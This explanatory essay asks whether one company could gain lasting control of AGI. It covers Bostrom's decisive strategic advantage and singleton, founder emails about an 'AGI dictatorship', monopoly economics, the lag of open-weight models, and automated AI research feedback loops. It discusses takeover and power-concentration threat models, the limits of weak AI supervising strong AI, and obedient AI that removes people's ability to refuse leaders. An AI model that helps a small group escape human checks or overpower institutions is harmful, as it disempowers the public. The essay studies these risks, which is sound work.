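# Control of AGI by a single company, and inequality from exclusive access to it

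## What would it mean for one company to control AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Cognitive work is roughly anything a person can do at a desk with a computer and a phone, such as writing software, running a payroll or preparing a lawsuit. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most advanced AI today. If one of them reached AGI well before the rest and stayed ahead, its leaders would control a technology no company has had before. Writers disagree about how much power and how much of the world's income this would bring. Some expect an extreme concentration of both, while others expect competition to make AI cheap and widely available, as it has with many earlier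 technologies.

A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the output is good. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train a model and to run it afterwards. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so models soon lose the label. Customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet and pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The developer keeps the model on machines it owns or rents, and can change it, withdraw it or refuse a customer. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone with enough compute can run it, and the developer can't take it back.

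### Control, access and gains

"Controlling AGI" covers three different things. Exclusive control means that one group alone decides what to train the strongest AI to do and what to use it for. Exclusive access means that only one group, or those it chooses, can use the strongest AI. Capture of gains is the share of the wealth created by AI that goes to the owners instead of to users, workers or the public. A company could have all three at once, but some hypothetical cases show that they can also occur separately.

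Suppose a company called Harbour builds the only AGI in the world and sells it to everyone on the same terms, at a price that a regulator holds close to the cost of running it. Everyone has access, and most of the gains go to the customers, who get an expert's work for a few cents. Harbour still has exclusive control. It decides what the AGI will refuse to do and how it answers questions about Harbour, and its board can change the AGI overnight, even though newspapers, ministries and rival firms rely on it.

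Suppose four companies have equally good models, and one of them, Ridge, stops selling its best model and keeps it for its own staff. Outsiders lose access to that model, but Ridge will struggle to take much of the world's income while its rivals sell the same abilities to everyone else. If the other three companies do what Ridge did, the public loses access to the strongest AI even though no company has a monopoly.

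Control of AGI and access to it can be almost completely exclusive without making any private owner rich. For example, a group of governments could own the only AGI through a joint laboratory, let only a few hundred approved scientists use it, and give away whatever they discover. Wealth can also concentrate when neither control nor access is exclusive. Suppose three companies sell equally strong AGI to anyone, but compute is so scarce that none of them can take on more customers. Each can charge nearly what the work is worth to the buyer, so the companies' owners get most of the new wealth.

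Stead and Hobbs draw part of this distinction in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They separate unequal access to the most advanced models from the case where a developer makes its AI widely available but the way the market works still lets it capture almost all of the economic benefit. They count a concentration of power as extreme only if the holder gains the power and uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Harbour, with its regulated price, doesn't meet that standard because it has the means to do great harm but hasn't done it.

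Capture of gains on the scale that some people fear would be new. 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, gives a useful baseline: no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. (80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on careers, and it ranks this problem among the most pressing in the world.)

### Where the worry comes from

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of its competitors that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project that used this lead to suppress its rivals could form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He allowed that a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or one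 dominant AI.

Bostrom's argument is mostly about how the leading project's head start compares with the speed of AI progress. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the nearest follower trailed the leader by one to sixty months. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, a lead of that size would let the first project finish the climb before the second had started. If the climb took decades, several projects would make it at the same time. As an illustration of a case in between, not a prediction, Bostrom imagines a climb that takes a year, with nine months to the point where the AI contributes most of its own improvement and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached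 the nine-month point. Such a lead, which would not be decisive in most industries, could be decisive here, depending on how much stronger the AI becomes in those last three months.

A company might not be the one to end up with this advantage. Bostrom thought that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that looked close to success, and that a project in the lead might be especially exposed to expropriation, taxation or an antitrust break-up. He also warned against confusing the people who build a system with the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. Its scientists answered to the US military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. A company's engineers answer to a shorter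 chain, made up of a chief executive, a board and the shareholders, and sometimes one person fills all three roles or close to it.

World domination need not be achieved by military force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes Bostrom's definition and explores whether the leader in AI could reach the same position by growing until it produces most of the world's output. The essay is mainly about countries. It rates the outcome as plausible but unlikely for a single company, because the company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, a very fast build-up of factories and robots, and a government that didn't intervene.

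People inside the industry were having a more personal version of this argument around the time Bostrom's book came out. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation that draws on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men had founded OpenAI with others later in 2015, as a nonprofit. Musk intensely disliked Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and complained in a 2016 email of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

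By 2017 the founders had worked out that AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. On 20 September two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent him and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI (2024) published it in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded him that he himself feared such a dictatorship from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and they thought it a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". (Tom's Hardware credits Musk with the phrase "AGI dictatorship".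 The words are Sutskever and Brockman's, describing his fear.)

In the 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman argued that the company's structure had to be safe whatever Musk later came to want. Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They didn't accuse him of lying, but thought he might change his mind as the company made real progress towards AGI. He had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that they hadn't been able to trust his judgement fully.

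These messages call for some caution because OpenAI released them while Musk was suing it, under its own headings, such as "Elon demanded majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". Musk had proposed something milder a week before the "Honest Thoughts" email. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly", and that on a board of sixteen his influence would fall to 25%. The words "absolute control" came from Sutskever and Brockman, not Musk, though his proposal doesn't answer their complaint, which was about relying on such plans. Musk replied nine minutes after their email that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI's board the following February.

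### The frontier in December 2026

No company has a monopoly on frontier AI today. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic tie at about 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a late-November comparison of the two companies. Google is close. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* placed its Gemini 4 Argon just behind the then joint leaders, and put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger models that they haven't released. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text, including an unreleased model that does better than anything OpenAI sells. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities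 for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, identified three unreleased models in those figures, the newest well above Anthropic's best public one. Each company measures on its own data, so an outsider can't tell from these charts which of the two is ahead. None of this is AGI yet. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the two top public models real tasks from Epoch's office, neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

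### If the AI does what its controllers want

A company can control AGI only if the AGI does what the company wants. Engineers can't yet guarantee that, and if they fail, it may be that no company controls the AGI. If they succeed completely, that danger is gone, but the question of who gives the AGI its orders remains.

It remains serious because large undertakings have always needed many people, and people can refuse. Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, as 80,000 Hours points out. Whoever leads an effort of that size has to convince the workforce that its work is at least acceptable, but an AI workforce needs no convincing. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about the top of an organisation. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have similarly depended on boards and senior executives. Leaders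 with loyal AI to carry out their orders directly might no longer need these people's support. A chief executive who wanted to break the law today would need engineers, lawyers and accountants to go along with it, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. Sutskever and Brockman's reply to Musk also looks stronger, because an engineer who resigns in protest does the company little harm once AI does the engineering.

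80,000 Hours lists several ways that extreme concentration might fail to happen. Rapid AI self-improvement may never come, or may stop early enough for slower developers to catch up. If commercial competition stays strong, ordinary customers will keep getting smarter models, which would narrow the differences in ability between people. If millions of people have obedient AI, everyone gets a capable assistant, including the people whose job is to watch the powerful. The danger is greatest when a small group has obedient AI and nobody else has anything close to it, so it depends heavily on whether one company could pull ahead of its competitors and stay there.

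## Does competition in AI tend to leave one supplier?

One company could end up alone at the frontier of AI without a dramatic breakthrough if the costs of the business drove its competitors out. This has sometimes happened with railways and telephone networks. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether it will happen in AI, and much of their disagreement is about how cheaply a latecomer can catch up with the leader.

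### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could supply the same total output. This tends to happen where starting up is expensive and each further unit is cheap. AI looks like a good candidate because training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs very little.

Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion, and running it costs $1 for each tax return it completes. A single firm that completes 10 billion returns spends $20 billion, or $2 a return. If two firms each train a model and complete 5 billion returns, each spends $15 billion, or $3 a return, because the industry has paid for training twice.

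The second firm may not last long. Once both firms have spent $10 billion on training, each can win customers by cutting its price, and doing so is worthwhile as long as the price stays above $1. At $1, neither firm recovers its training costs. A firm that expects this stays out, and the remaining firm can charge well over $2.

If the second firm waits until better methods let it match the leader's older model for $1 billion, it can complete 5 billion returns for a total of $6 billion, or $1.20 a return. The leader will then struggle to keep charging $2 for the old model, though it can still charge a high price for a newer one that the second firm can't match yet.

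Strictly speaking, this is still a natural monopoly, because the leader could do the follower's 5 billion returns for $1 each and save the $1 billion the follower spends on training. The leader could also drop its price to $1 so that the follower never recovers its money. Open-weight models make that threat much weaker. Once a follower publishes its parameters, any firm with enough compute can sell the same work for about $1 without paying for training. Some company still has to spend the $1 billion and give the model away, but a few have had reasons to. Meta did so with its Llama models, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this didn't undercut Meta's main income, advertising.

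### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra described the AI market of 2024 as fiercely competitive, but they saw several forces that could concentrate it. The most basic is the cost of training. Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, and by simple extrapolation a model would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each firm has to spend $10 billion a year on training. Six firms can survive. If the cost of training then triples while the $60 billion only doubles, only four can survive. Korinek and Vipra didn't claim to know whether costs or revenues would rise faster.

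A newcomer also needs chips, data and skilled researchers, which are hard to get even with plenty of money. Nvidia had about 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, by one estimate from early 2024. The owners of large internet platforms have data that nobody else can train on, and many websites were starting to block AI companies from collecting theirs; 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Skilled researchers prefer to work at companies that already have a lot of compute, so a new company has to pay them extra to move.

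Under this kind of pressure, a market can "tip" towards one or two suppliers. Many internet platforms of the early 2000s competed for years at a loss, until the losses became unbearable and one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra thought that AI shared some of the causes, such as economies of scale and users who don't bother to switch. One important cause was much weaker in AI, because a chatbot doesn't become more useful when your friends join it, as a social network does.

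They also worried about vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. At the time, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) and was also building rival models. It could have used its control of that supply to stifle OpenAI's business. Google makes its own AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into Gmail and its other products.

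In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that although there are many AI applications, a few companies control the layers beneath them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines needed to print the smallest chips, and three American companies dominate cloud computing. Among models, they expected the company with the first popular product to have an advantage, because it could train on data from its users and so improve the product, which would attract more users. They thought many fields would probably end up with only one or a few underlying models. Open-weight models did little to reassure them, because a company that builds on one may still have to rent computing from the same three cloud providers.

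### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that AI has high fixed costs and low running costs, but deny that this is enough to make it a natural monopoly. They argue that the fixed cost must also be large compared with the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, against about $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models and an expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025. An industry with those costs and revenues can pay for several training runs.

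The comparison makes entry look a little easier than it is, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for the next model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a stylised example in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. That is a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money overall because it is already spending $10 billion on the successor. A rival would need investors willing to cover a similar loss.

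Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that most rivals don't need to be at the frontier and can follow close behind for far less money. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Performance also rises very slowly with compute, so a slightly worse model is much cheaper to train. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes the research that made the run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's run without redoing the research.

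A cost that halves every eight months takes about 27 months to fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. But followers roughly catch up within a few months, as the measurements below show. So they must spend well over a tenth of what the leader spent, accept slightly lower quality, or save money by learning from the leader. The last possibility matters a lot if the leader stops disclosing its work.

Goldstein and Salib argue against the data loop, saying that AI companies now rely on reinforcement learning more than on feeding their models more human text. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a hard problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good practice problems, and hardly at all on the number of users. Korinek and Vipra had already granted that user data wasn't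 the main source of better models. But user data may matter more for AI agents than Goldstein and Salib suggest. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic improved its coding agent, Claude Code, with quick feedback from its own programmers and later from millions of outside users. Practice problems also take compute and expensive staff, so reinforcement learning may give the advantage to companies with more money instead of those with more data.

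Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, Goldstein and Salib end their reply by arguing that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from being first. A leader earns high profits for a few months until followers compete them away, and then has to build something better. They think the market in early 2026, with about four companies at the frontier and many others just behind, might be close to ideal.

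In the tax example, suppose the leader sells its 10 billion returns evenly over a year and the follower arrives after four months. If the leader then earns nothing above its running costs, it has to recover the whole $10 billion on the first 3.3 billion returns. It would have to charge about $4 per return, twice what it needed with no competitor all year. So the theory works only if customers will pay a large premium for capability a few months ahead of the follower's.

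### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are the clearest test of how quickly competitors can follow the leaders. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the gap at about three months, according to its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until someone releases a new model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its developer published the parameters. Most of the major open-weight releases that Raschka lists since 2024 were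 two to six months behind when they came out.

The lag is longer in some kinds of work. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The usual figures may also understate the lag. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers can't see in advance.

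### What could break fast following

All of these figures measure the distance to models that the public can use, not to the stronger ones that the leading companies hold back. If a company keeps each model to itself for six months before selling it, a follower three months behind its public models is nine months behind its best internal ones.

A leader that stopped releasing models altogether would also leave followers with less to learn from. They could no longer train on its answers (distillation) or study its products to see what was possible. They would still have public research, cheaper chips and the occasional engineer who left the leader to join them. Korinek and Vipra observe that most AI companies published their methods fairly freely until late 2022 and then became secretive, which made it harder for new companies to catch up. But a leader that sells nothing has to raise its $10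 billion some other way. With several companies near the frontier, it would also lose customers to the others. So a company would probably stop selling its best model only if it had a more profitable use for it, such as building the next one.

Scarce chips are a more immediate problem. The tax example assumed the follower could buy all the compute it wanted at $1 a return. Suppose instead that chips run short and the follower has to pay $4, while the leader signed long contracts earlier and still pays $1. The follower's average cost rises from $1.20 to $4.20. The leader can charge $4 and keep every customer it has the compute to serve, even if the follower got its model for free.

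A shortage like this may be developing. Mantell and Stewart reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. So far, the followers haven't been shut out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice what OpenAI had been handling for its business customers at the end of March.

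Goldstein and Salib explicitly leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They agree that those markets look more concentrated than the one for models, but take no position on how they will develop. The omission is reasonable in a short essay, but it leaves a large gap in their argument, because a company that can't get chips can't follow the leader. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes the related point that a customer may be choosing among several models that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

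Still, a monopoly in chips wouldn't necessarily produce a monopoly in AI. A chip maker with no frontier model does better with many customers bidding against each other than with one customer who can dictate terms. The risk is greater when the company that owns the chips or the cloud also sells a frontier model, as Google does.

A leader's pricing power also depends on how much customers value having a model that is a few months newer. Goldstein and Salib say that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do, which could be a small share of the market or most of it. Customers have been willing to pay for the best models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026. Yet according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, the best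 open-weight model was only three points behind the leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Some of Anthropic's customers may be paying more only because they haven't switched yet. Cloutier and colleagues think that the newest open-weight models can do many of the tasks that brought in this revenue, which would put a good part of it at risk.

Whether competition leaves one supplier probably depends on the kind of work. Once a model can fill in a tax return without mistakes, a better model adds almost nothing, and followers will push the price down towards the cost of running it. Other work is a contest between people using different models. If a hacker has a better model than a bank's security team, the bank is still at a disadvantage even if its own model would have been the best in the world four months ago. The same goes for traders and for the two sides in a war. In a contest,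 people pay for the lead itself, however good the older models become, so fast following does much less to limit the leader's advantage. These uses also matter most for power over other people.

### How many suppliers are left?

According to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI took 39% of the world's spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30%, and Google took 7%. Anthropic was counted among the "others". By August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues were referring in passing to "the OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". OpenAI's sales had passed a rate of $25 billion a year in March, but that was too long before the August estimate for Anthropic to calculate market shares from the two. Still, Anthropic's rise to become one of the two largest companies makes it unlikely that the market had already tipped towards OpenAI in 2023, though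 the market was still some way from having many sellers.

Companies have both entered and left the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone with enough money could reach the frontier, but few people have that much. Several smaller firms gave up in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence, which looked to regulators like a disguised takeover. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of training contributed heavily to all three deals. ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from a research centre that is generally wary of competition regulation, concludes that lasting market power (the ability to keep prices above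 cost without losing customers) remains "elusive" after several years of predictions.

Amodei told Patel that AI wouldn't be a monopoly and would end up with "three, maybe four" suppliers, like cloud computing. Entry takes enormous capital and rare skills, and an investor with $100 billion to spend would know that another competitor would lower everyone's profits, including its own. The models also differ enough to give customers reasons to prefer one or another. Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast, since regulators want to avoid a monopoly and investors want profits, but it fits the present market fairly well.

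It also implies that prices will stay above cost. Amodei has in mind Cournot competition, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price settles at whatever level sells it all. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra saw something closer to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another until the price barely covers running costs. Which of the two describes AI better may depend on whether firms have spare compute. A firm with idle chips gains by undercutting its rivals, but one that has sold all its computing time gains nothing by cutting its price.

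Patel wasn't convinced that the profits would last, because a company earns them only while its model is ahead, and knowledge of how to build AI spreads unusually fast. Amodei granted one good argument for that view. If AI models learn to build other AI models, the ability could spread through the whole economy and leave no company with an advantage. Korinek and Vipra consider the same possibility but conclude that the company with the best in-house models would build the next ones sooner, and the others would fall further and further behind.

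## Could automated AI research give one company a lasting lead?

Korinek and Vipra fear that a feedback loop could make one company's lead keep growing. To make a better model, a company needs people to think of improvements, write code, run experiments, work out why a training run has crashed and decide which results to use in the next full-sized model. An AI that does part of this work speeds up the research, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is also better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Very rapid AI progress caused by this loop is called an intelligence explosion. It hasn't happened yet, but AI already does a good deal of AI research, and the first company to automate most of it could pull away from the others.

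### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

Suppose that two companies follow the same path, one three months ahead of the other, and that capability is measured by something like how much research a model gets through in a day. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead contains three doublings, so the leader is 2³ = 8 times as capable.

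The ratio shrinks again if the leader hits a limit. Suppose each company's AI is at level 1 when it takes over the research, doubles every month for six months, and then stops improving at 64. The table counts months from when the leader's AI takes over and ignores the follower's slow progress before its own AI does.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
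| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 7 | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 2 times |
| 9 | 64 | 64 | none |

The leader is eight times ahead for three months, and three months later the advantage is gone. If the burst had lasted only one month, the leader would never have been more than twice as capable. So a company gets a large lead only if its AI improves a lot in the time it takes the others to reach its current level, and it keeps that lead only while the rapid improvement continues. To keep it longer, the company has to use its temporary advantage to hold the others back, for example by buying up the chips they need.

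How long the improvement continues depends on how much each advance helps with the next. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the tenth takes about 24 days, but if each takes 25% longer, the tenth takes nearly four years. Better AI researchers shorten the time each doubling takes, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lengthens it. A modest difference in the balance between these two effects determines whether progress accelerates explosively or slows down.

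### Relying on the leader for protection from the leader

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would become enormous soon after AI matched people at AI research.

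A large lead would be dangerous because people increasingly use AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already need it to find flaws in their programs before an attacker's AI does, and auditors may soon need it to catch fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to notice. This works as long as the defender's AI is roughly as good as the attacker's. If one company's AI were far ahead, nobody else's could keep it in check. If that company were Anthropic, which makes Claude, the public might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude, as Cotra puts it.

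The leading company could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would then depend on the company. It could also keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

The argument assumes that a weaker AI can't supervise a much stronger one. That is plausible in a direct contest, such as breaking into a network, but a weak program can check a long mathematical proof that it could never have found. How far this extends to checking an AI's behaviour is an open research problem, and it would be unwise to count on a good answer before one company gains a lasting lead.

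### Would the leader keep its best model to itself?

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, whether or not outsiders can use it. It normally begins before release. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives separate dates for when staff got access to the model Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. The question is how long a company would want the interval between internal access and release to be.

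Safety can be a good reason for a company to delay releasing a model. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software. Selling such a model to everyone at once gives attackers access at the same time as defenders. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a model back to give defenders time or because it wants to keep exclusive access.

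Anthropic also tries to keep its research from helping competitors. It let METR's staff examine this research, but blacked out most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A company's researchers also compete with its customers for chips. According to *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese report by 龙 on OpenAI's data, the company's median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and the tenth of researchers who used it most were using over $7,000 worth. At 250 working days a year, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million a year per researcher, which OpenAI gives up in sales if customers would have bought the same computing time. Giving up those sales makes sense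 only if the company expects the research to be worth more, which will be true more often as AI gets better at research.

The main reason to release a model is money. Anthropic's annual rate of sales grew by $18 billion between May and July 2026, and OpenAI's passed $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026). Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for compute, which pays for better models, which bring in more revenue. A company that withdrew from the market would lose this feedback loop and what it learns from its users.

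But a company can sell its second-best model and keep the best. The article Willison quotes was headlined "Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". If customers mostly buy the cheaper models, a company that withholds its best one would sacrifice little revenue. A leader might therefore never have to choose between selling AI and using it, and its customers might not notice the growing gap between the models they could buy and the one the company kept.

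### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that divides a frontier company's work into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Anthropic had its own models do the rating.

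The 26% figure is rough because a model may rate related models too generously. Part of the steep rise may also come from the counting method, if work is added to the total only once Claude leads it. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't make research a quarter faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. In practice, it also helps with much of the remaining work.

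Claude does well at work with a clear goal. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a version of the problem that Cotra's argument depends on, which is how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't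 carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The researcher's choice was easier to beat because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when it was a bad one. Still, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 scored only 51% on the same test.

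The amount of code people produce is a worse guide. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) showed that this fits two quite different situations. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers moved their time to other work that was holding them up. Or AI might have made coding only moderately faster, and the extra code was very useful. People's own impressions are also hard to interpret. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

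METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

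With that speedup, capability in the earlier example would double every six months instead of every year, and a three-month lead would give a 1.41-fold advantage in capability (2^(3/6)) instead of 1.19-fold. That's a real change, but it is still far from eightfold, which would require progress to be twelve times as fast as it used to be.

The acceleration may be smaller than METR estimates. The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed none. These abilities are also getting harder to measure, according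 to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Outsiders also see only part of the progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This does not establish how many months internal models are ahead of public ones. But if progress were twice as fast as before, a company that held a model back for six months would be hiding as much progress as used to take a year.

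A company's public statements may not show how much AI is speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

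### What could let rivals catch up?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, however quickly they have them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how good the training methods are. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, the methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that

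progress in methods = √(labour × compute for experiments).

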